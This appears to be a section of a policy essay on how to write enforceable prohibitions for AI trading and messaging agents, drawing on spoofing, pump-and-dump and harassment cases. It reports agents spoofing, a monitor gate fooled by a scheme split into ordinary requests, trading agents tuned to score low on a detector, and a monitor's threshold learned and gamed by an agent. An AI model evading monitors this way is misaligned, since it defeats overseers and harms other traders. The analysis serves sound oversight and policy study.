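Most trading sequences that show the pattern are honest, because the pattern is only 18 times as common in spoofing as in honest trading, while honest sequences outnumber spoofing ones by 999 to 1. Catching every spoofer instead of 90% would raise the share of these sequences that are spoofing only to 2.0%. That share depends much more on how often honest traders show the pattern.

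| Honest sequences that show the pattern | Sequences flagged | Share of flagged sequences that are spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,850 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,899 | 47.4% |

Even in the first row, the rule is useful for deciding where to look. An investigator who picks a flagged sequence is almost 18 times as likely to find spoofing as one who picks at random. But a program that blocked every flagged sequence would stop 49,950 honest ones to stop 900 spoofing ones. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if a spoofing sequence does at least 55.5 times as much harm as blocking an honest one. The false alarms may also fall mainly on one kind of trader. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 market simulation in which a learned detector flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a legitimate large market maker.

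### A pump-and-dump in ordinary steps

These figures are based on judging one trader's orders, but several agents can divide a scheme between them. In a pump-and-dump, organisers acquire or create an asset, promote it to raise the price, and sell to the people they have attracted. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, September 2026) examined such a scheme on a virtual exchange.

Ten agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, traded cryptocurrencies, sent public and private messages, and could create tokens. The researchers ran the market eight times for 72 rounds each. Prices of the established currencies rose in four runs and fell in the other four. In half of the runs, a gate checked each financial request and allowed, flagged or blocked it, and only blocking stopped the request. The gate was a language model with hints from a list of ten suspicious patterns. It received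 the agent's requests, a limited memory and up to five of that agent's earlier messages, but not what the other agents were writing.

The prompts assigned the manipulative roles. They told one agent, a "whale" with $500,000, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and they even mentioned MOON as an example of a token. The study therefore cannot show whether agents would invent such a scheme. It does show what the scheme looks like to a gate that judges it in pieces. One run went as follows:

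- **Round 1.** The whale created MOON, kept about 35 million tokens and privately asked the promoter to build "community momentum". The gate flagged the launch but let it through.
- **Round 2.** The promoter acquired some MOON, publicly predicted that the price would rise three to five times, and privately planned to sell in round 5. A small investor then bought MOON, citing the promoter's analysis.
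- **Round 3.** The whale and the promoter tried to sell, and the gate blocked both. The investor sold about half of its tokens.
- **Rounds 49 to 52.** The whale tried to sell four more times, and the gate blocked each attempt.
- **Round 53.** The whale tried again. This time the gate only flagged the request, and by the end of the round the whale had no MOON left.

Each request could be ordinary by itself, since people create, buy and sell tokens for many reasons. Somebody can see the scheme only by connecting the requests with the messages and with who held what. Under Li and colleagues' criteria, a single sale or a single enthusiastic message is never enough for a pump-and-dump. A gate with access to every agent's messages and holdings would have had a much better chance of detecting the scheme, so most of the failure here comes from missing information about the circumstances. Purpose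 still matters, though. For spoofing, the same criteria require "a non-bona-fide order", meaning one that the trader did not genuinely want to trade, and this would not necessarily be clear even from all the logs combined.

In the four runs with a gate, the gate put 2,878 of 5,435 requests into a suspicious category and blocked 503 of them. It blocked 46% of requests it labelled as pump-and-dump, but only 11% of those it labelled as coordinated manipulation. The difference fits the idea that coordination is harder to judge one request at a time, but it does not measure the gate's accuracy, because the same gate chose both the labels and the verdicts.

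Li and colleagues also don't claim that anyone lost money. After selling half of its tokens, the small investor had slightly more cash than before it bought them. The timing makes it likely that the flagged request in round 53 emptied the whale's account, but the logs aren't enough to prove it.

### Don't speed limits work?

Speed limits are a poor measure of dangerous driving. Someone driving at 80 on an empty motorway may endanger nobody, while someone driving at 60 in fog may kill someone. Few people think this makes speed limits pointless, so it may seem unfair to expect a list of forbidden actions for AI agents to be more accurate.

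As the objection says, a rule can reduce a wrong without matching it exactly. Speed limits reduce harm directly because speed makes crashes worse whatever the driver intends, and they delay careful drivers by only a few minutes. But a cancelled order does no harm by itself. A ban on quick cancellations would help only by stopping the few cancellations that withdraw decoy orders, and it would force honest market makers to trade at out-of-date prices.

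The comparison works better for harassment. A finance company could limit its debt-collecting agent to two texts a week without losing much, and a similar limit would have spared Amanda Roberts most of her bank's 547 calls. But Daniel could send Nadia only two texts a week and still frighten her, because she has told him never to contact her.

American securities law sometimes combines easily checked limits with a test of purpose. When a company buys back its own shares, the SEC offers a safe harbour, which the D.C. Circuit described in Markowski's case as a set of limits on timing, volume and price. Purchases outside the limits are not automatically manipulation, but the SEC may take action against them. The limits settle many easy cases with little effort, leaving the parties to argue about purpose in the others.

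*Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) argues that an exclusive focus on intent confuses intent with harm and leaves markets poorly protected. That is a reasonable case for adding rules about harm, but such rules would create a different prohibition. They would not make it easier to tell from an order book who has committed the present offence.

### Would a longer list be enough?

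With enough work, the list might still cover nearly everything that matters. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It examined how far fixed checks can enforce the rules agents are supposed to follow. In three benchmarks (standard tests) with specific rules, such checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and simple checks were enough for 95% of those. For example, an airline's booking system can refuse to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, so the airline need not rely on the agent to remember the rule.

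When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The fixed checks eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. This is a strong reason to write lists of forbidden actions for agents with narrow jobs.

The 74% does not carry over to agents in general. Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. Many stated no requirements at all, and others gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The few with verifiable rules all tested agents with a limited set of tasks and tools, so the 74% comes from the settings where a list is most likely to work.

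Making the list longer also helps only up to a point. Suppose each record consists of 20 yes-or-no facts about a sequence of orders. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible records, and the most detailed list would give a separate verdict for each. The spoofer and the market maker would still have the same record, so they would get the same verdict.

The airline avoids this problem because it writes its own rules and can base them on facts in its database. For example, it can let passengers cancel only before departure. An exchange can ban cancelling large orders within a second of placing them, but it cannot change how Congress defined spoofing.

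## How else can a prohibition on an agent be written?

An agent has to be able to follow a list of forbidden actions, and an overseer has to be able to check whether it did. A rule may work well for only one of these purposes. For example, an agent might be able to follow the rule "do not place orders you mean to cancel" even though nobody could verify from its orders that it had.

Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguished conduct rules from decision rules in criminal law. Conduct rules set out how the public should behave, while decision rules set out how judges and other officials should treat people who may have misbehaved.

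### Two soundproof rooms

Dan-Cohen traced the idea to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who noticed that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to have convicted thieves hanged are separate laws for different audiences. Bentham thought the order to judges also served as an order to everyone else not to steal, which suggests lawmakers need only one rule. Dan-Cohen replied that the best instruction for a judge may differ from the best one for the public.

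Dan-Cohen used the example of duress, when someone commits a crime because of threats. If the law excuses such people, others may give in to threats too easily, but if it doesn't, judges have to punish people for yielding to pressure that the judges might not have resisted themselves. He imagined the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms. Lawmakers could then tell the public never to commit crimes, and tell judges to excuse anyone who acted under duress. In reality, people hear much of what lawmakers tell judges, so the two instructions interfere with each other.

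It is easier to keep the rule that investigators use hidden from an AI agent than from a person. A trading firm can instruct its agent not to place orders it means to cancel, while the exchange tells its investigators to examine any trader whose small orders trade 100 times as often as its large ones. An agent that knew this threshold could place the prohibited orders and avoid examination by keeping its ratio at 99.

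An agent may learn the threshold without ever seeing it. Dan-Cohen acknowledged that people in the public's room might guess the judges' rules from the pattern of the judges' decisions. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it receives the same kind of pattern.

Whether an agent can follow the conduct rule depends on how it works. A language-model agent that plans to post 300 contracts, wait for its small bid to trade and then withdraw the 300 contracts can recognise that its plan includes the cancellation. A model-free agent with only a table of expected rewards has no plan to compare with the rule, so its developer would have to change its training or its available actions.

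### Making decoys expensive

A proxy rule forbids an easily observed act because it often accompanies the wrong that the rule is meant to prevent. For example, an exchange could try to deter spoofing by requiring every order to stay open for a minimum time. It would need only its own timestamps to enforce this, and would not have to identify which traders are spoofing.

In the oil market, the buying agent's decoys raised its chance of saving $200 by 60 percentage points, which was worth $120 on average, but it would lose $3,000 if somebody bought all 300 contracts. The decoys are therefore worth posting only while the chance of that is below

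$$\frac{120}{3{,}000}=4\%.$$

When the offers expired after half a second, the chance was 1%. Suppose a five-second minimum raises the chance to 5% and changes nothing else. The decoys then lose $30 on average, so a profit-seeking agent will stop posting them.

The minimum also applies to honest traders. If news of a fire at an export terminal lifts the price to $70.15, a market maker with 100 contracts on offer at each of $70.04, $70.05 and $70.06 cannot withdraw them. Faster traders buy all 300 for $30,000 less than they are now worth. A market maker who expects this will post fewer offers or ask higher prices, so other traders will pay more. The rule is over-inclusive because it forbids harmless cancellations, and it is also under-inclusive because it does not deter a spoofer who expects to gain enough to accept the extra risk.

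European Union law takes a milder approach by requiring trading venues to be able to limit a member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. A spoofer could stay within such a limit by making many small genuine trades.

### Forbidding the effect

An effect-based rule forbids causing a stated result, whatever the actor's purpose. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (2014) is close to such a rule. Its definition of manipulation includes orders that give, or are likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, and orders that secure an abnormal or artificial price. A trader has a defence if she establishes that she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts.

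The engineer who tests a connection with a live order meets the American definition of spoofing. But if her order is for one contract in a busy market, it is unlikely to mislead anyone, so Article 12 probably does not cover it. An agent that accidentally floods the market with large false orders may fall outside the American definition, because it may have no intent to cancel them. Article 12 may still cover it, because the orders can give a misleading signal.

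Intent is harder to leave out of a prohibition that covers the two agents in the oil market. Both posted offers to sell 300 contracts, which signalled that somebody wanted to sell. Whether that signal was true depended only on whether the agent wanted to sell, and the buying agent did not. Cornerstone Research's *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) makes the same point about actual investigations. EU and UK law do not require manipulative intent, but a trader's intent is almost always relevant to whether an impression was false or a price artificial. Authorities also do not have to show that prices moved.

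A legislature could avoid the problem by forbidding any order that moves the price and is then withdrawn. An exchange could check compliance with that rule, but the rule would apply to both agents.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Suppose a finance company's debt-collecting agent falsely tells Nadia that bailiffs will arrive tomorrow, and she takes out a ruinous loan to pay. The company cannot escape the ban just by showing that it never aimed to distort her decision.

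The same provision requires manipulative or deceptive techniques to be "purposefully" so, which brings back part of the mental element. A companion ban on exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation also covers "the objective, or the effect" but omits "purposefully". Under either ban, an investigator has to work out what Nadia would otherwise have decided, and cannot determine that from the agent's log.

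A harassment rule based only on effects might forbid causing someone alarm on two occasions. Nadia could supply the evidence herself, and nobody would need to establish what the sender knew. But the rule would also cover a stranger who frightened a nervous person by dialling a wrong number twice.

### Taking away the cancel button

If an agent cannot place misleading orders, an overseer does not have to judge them. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested this with a Q-learning trader in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders, ten of whom used the order book to predict price moves. The Q-learning trader's reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange.

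Byrd wrote a spoofing program and used its orders to train a detector. The detector scored a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations from 0 to 1, with high scores for sequences that resembled the program's. He then compared several versions of the learning trader. The restricted version could only buy at the available price, sell its stock or wait. The unrestricted version could also post bids below the best price, move them and cancel them.

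Two further versions had the same freedom but used the detector during training. In one, the detector reduced the reward $r$ for a profitable sale according to its score $\Theta$:

$$r'=r(1-\Theta).$$

The trader therefore received a reward of $20 for a $100 profit with a score of 0.8. In the other version, the detector made the trader less likely to choose actions that would make its recent record look like spoofing.

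| Version | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Order-book traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | –$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | –$756,587 |
| Detector reduces reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | –$86,130 |
| Detector affects choice of action | $21,871 | 0.043 | –$83,964 |

The restricted trader made money without spoofing, but it earned less than 1% as much as the unrestricted one. With one of the five learning methods that Byrd tried, however, it lost an average of $58 a day.

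The experiment does not isolate the effect of removing cancellations, because the restricted trader could not post waiting orders either. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) more precisely describes the finding as showing that a profit-seeking trader could discover spoofing as long as it could both place and cancel limit orders. A trader that could post orders but never withdraw them would risk trading at an out-of-date price on every order. Byrd's restriction also could not apply to a whole market, because nobody would post offers if every trader could only accept existing ones.

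The versions that used the detector kept about a third of the unrestricted trader's profit and received low scores from it. But the traders who relied on the order book still lost almost 50 times as much as they did with the restricted trader. Some of these losses may have come from honest competition, but the trader may also have found ways to mislead them that the detector did not recognise. Byrd equated spoofing with a high detector score and acknowledged that such guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. Both he and *The Agentic Regulator* mention a model, trained in another simulation, that learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making.

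Spoofing was probably easier to detect in the simulation than it would be on a real exchange. One version of the detector, given only whether each action was an order or a cancellation, missed 18 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 556 honest ones, out of roughly half a million. This suggests that the simulation's honest traders seldom cancelled orders as the spoofer did, whereas honest high-frequency traders on a real exchange cancel nearly all their orders. Byrd also knew which sequences to label as spoofing because he had written the spoofer, but an exchange would have to establish each trader's intent first.

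### Asking for permission first

For offences that depend on authorisation, a program can check permission before the agent acts. Suppose a security company's agent can connect only to servers on a list of signed contracts. The list would keep the agent out of any other server, so it could not do what Boris did. But the agent could still repeat Clara's mistake, because her client had typed the wrong address on the list. The company could prevent that by requiring each owner to place an agreed code on the server before the test began.

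A similar check can stop unwanted messages. When Nadia asks the finance company not to text her, an employee or a program records the request, and the messaging system then blocks the next text. The check doesn't depend on whether another text would be oppressive. It can wrongly block a message if Nadia changes her mind in a phone call that nobody records, and it won't stop a frightening message sent before she makes the request.

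Permission checks work less well when someone has permission only for a particular purpose. Nathan Van Buren's police account gave him access to the licence-plate database, so a permission check would not have stopped him from searching it in exchange for money. Permission checks are no use against spoofing, because the exchange allows both spoofers and market makers to cancel their orders.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

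A prohibition can be written as a rule with an exact limit, such as "no more than two texts a week", or as a standard, such as "do not harass anyone", which leaves most of the decision to the agent. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court settles much of the content of a standard afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply each time, so rules tend to suit conduct that is frequent and varies little, while standards tend to suit rare and varied conduct.

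A language model may change this balance, because it can easily consider a standard before every message. But the overseer's work may not fall as much, since somebody still has to check whether the agent applied the standard well.

Kaplow's distinction also leaves out the problem of hidden facts. The American ban on spoofing is mostly a rule in his sense, because Congress decided in advance that intent to cancel makes an order unlawful. But the ban is still not easy to enforce, because that intent is hidden.

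In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose relying much more widely on the agent's judgement. They want the law to impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and to require developers to design agents that refuse illegal instructions. They think the case for this is strongest for agents that exercise government power. They would not require perfect obedience to every law and would let an agent take some legal risk.

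They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their principal. A drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police behaves like a henchman. He looks just like a driver who respects the law, and a careful AI henchman would be equally hard to recognise while it was being watched.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid the conduct part of an offence even if it cannot have a guilty mind. It would never make a false statement while trying to obtain someone's property, whether or not it could know that the statement was false. They call the resulting offence "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human version. This rule would be harsh on Martin, who honestly believed that his goods were in stock, but it seems reasonable for an agent that can have the stock checked before it gives a date.

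Removing the intent element works only if the conduct is undesirable in itself. Without intent, all that remains of the American definition of spoofing is "bidding or offering", and an agent that avoided it could not trade. Similarly, a ban on structuring that ignored purpose would stop an agent from depositing cash. O'Keefe and colleagues offer a second version, which would cover conduct only if a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harmful consequence. That fits harassment well, since the English Act already uses a similar test. For spoofing, somebody would still have to decide which consequences count as harmful, because an honest selling agent can also foresee that its offers will lower the price.

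*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could follow the rules that would apply to a human, whether or not those rules legally bind an AI system. It presents legal compliance as a minimum and does not claim that compliance alone would make an agent safe or ethical. It also points out that someone must choose whose law the agent follows. For example, the agent may have to refuse to send the engineer's test order under American law, but could probably send it under European law. The choice might depend on where the agent operates, where its developer or user is based, or whom its actions affect.

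### What developers tell their models

Developers already give models written principles that combine rules with judgement. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms. It says that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but can produce bad results in situations their authors did not foresee. Hart gives a similar reason for leaving some choices open.

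The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec that *Law-Following AI* quotes instructs models to "comply with applicable laws" and forbids them to take illegal actions directly. An agent that follows this has to find the relevant law, interpret it and check its own plan against it. It could not justify posting decoy orders on the grounds that the document never mentions spoofing.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines the legal foundations and technical feasibility of building obedience to law into agents. Feasibility is the more pressing concern for an overseer, because written principles guide an agent only as far as its training makes it follow them.

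There is little direct evidence of how well agents apply general legal prohibitions to their own conduct. Kolt and colleagues report that, with few exceptions, evaluations measure how well AI systems perform legal work, not whether agents obey the law while doing other jobs. Studies of language models as judges do not provide this evidence either, because a model can apply a decision rule correctly to someone else and still break the corresponding conduct rule.

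A more relevant test would resemble an example in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), in which a founder asks one agent for market research, another for a prototype and a third for growth forecasts to show investors. Nobody mentions fraud, but the third agent can mislead investors by making the forecasts too optimistic. Evaluators would need to know whether the forecasts were misleading and whether the agent had information showing that they were.

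The closest results so far come from Hong and colleagues, who found that agents often broke much narrower rules when the rules appeared only in the prompt. Those rules were also clearer than "do not harass anyone", which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. The results do not show how often an agent would misapply a broad standard, which may depend more on its training.

### Holding the firm responsible

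A legislature could also aim the prohibition at the people behind the agent. Ayres and Balkin argue that these people should answer for the harm, since they choose to use a technology that creates risks for others. Replacing an employee with software should not reduce the care a firm owes.

They propose that where an offence requires intention, the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the test should be whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. In defamation, for example, they would compare a language model that falsely accuses someone of a crime to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output and keep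 testing the system.

This would close a gap that Byrd noticed in the American spoofing rules. The ban requires more than recklessness, so a firm whose agent accidentally learns to spoof may not have violated it.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that the worry about self-censorship in *Counterman* does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and is not silenced by fear of punishment. They are probably right about the software, but its owners can still fear liability. A finance company that might be liable for any upsetting message could stop its agent from sending useful reminders. A standard of reasonable care reduces this danger, because a company that had tested its agent and responded to complaints would have a defence.

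The presumption of intent is riskier. Like Ashton's "implicit aim", it would treat the honest seller in the oil market as a spoofer, because that agent can also foresee that its large offers will help its small bid. Asking whether the firm took enough care works better here. A regulator could ask whether the firm had tested what its agent did when the small bid was removed. An honest firm would have a good answer, and a firm that had never checked could be at fault even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone.

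A legislature could drop intent from the law of market manipulation. Prosecutors would no longer have to look for a purpose in a neural network, and firms would have a strong reason to prevent manipulation. But a firm could be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution, and so could a human trader who honestly changed her mind about an order. Such liability may be acceptable when the remedy is to switch off an agent or return its profits, but it is much harder to defend when the penalty is prison.

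Removing the intent requirement might also deter less misconduct than its supporters hope. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already requires no manipulative intent, but *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under it can still fail to deter manipulation by AI traders, because EU law does not make wrongdoers bear the full costs.

Gervais and Nay would keep the intent requirement and let courts use a set of factors to decide when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They treat whether an agent should be a legal person as a separate question. Their approach could spare the honest seller if the factors included tests of what the agent's behaviour depended on, but a court would probably have to apply the factors case by case, after the harm had occurred.

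### Two traders and two debtors

The options differ most when a wrongful act looks the same as a harmless one. The buying and selling agents in the oil market are an example for spoofing. For harassment, suppose a finance company's agent texts two customers every evening. Nadia has told the company to stop, while Tom has asked for a nightly reminder until he pays.

| Form of prohibition | What somebody must observe | The two trading agents | The texts to Nadia and Tom |
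|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy rule: minimum time for orders, two texts a week | Times and numbers | Makes decoys risky, but exposes the honest seller to losses | Still lets two unwanted texts a week reach Nadia, and blocks most of Tom's reminders |
| Effect-based rule | The signal or price change, or the recipient's distress | Separates them only if somebody can tell whether the offers were genuine | Covers Nadia's texts if they distress her, and normally spares Tom's |
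| Removing the capability | Which actions the agent can take | Prevents decoys, and the honest seller's offers too | Stops both if the agent cannot send texts |
| Permission check | A reliable record of consent | Lets both cancel | Blocks Nadia's texts and allows Tom's |
| The agent's own judgement | Nothing before it acts, but tests of whether it obeys | Can separate them if each agent recognises its own plan | Can separate them if the agent knows what each customer asked for |
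| Reasonable care by the firm | Design, testing and response to warnings | Makes the buying agent's firm liable if it carelessly failed to look for decoys | Makes the company liable if it carelessly ignored Nadia's request |
| Presumed intent | The foreseeable consequences | May treat both as spoofers | Covers Nadia's texts if alarm was foreseeable, and spares Tom's |

The permission check does so well in the last column because Nadia and Tom have each told the company what they want. The agent's judgement could do equally well there, but only if the company passes their requests on to the agent. For the trading agents, no customer can supply the missing fact, so a firm that asks its agent to avoid decoys has to test whether the agent obeys.
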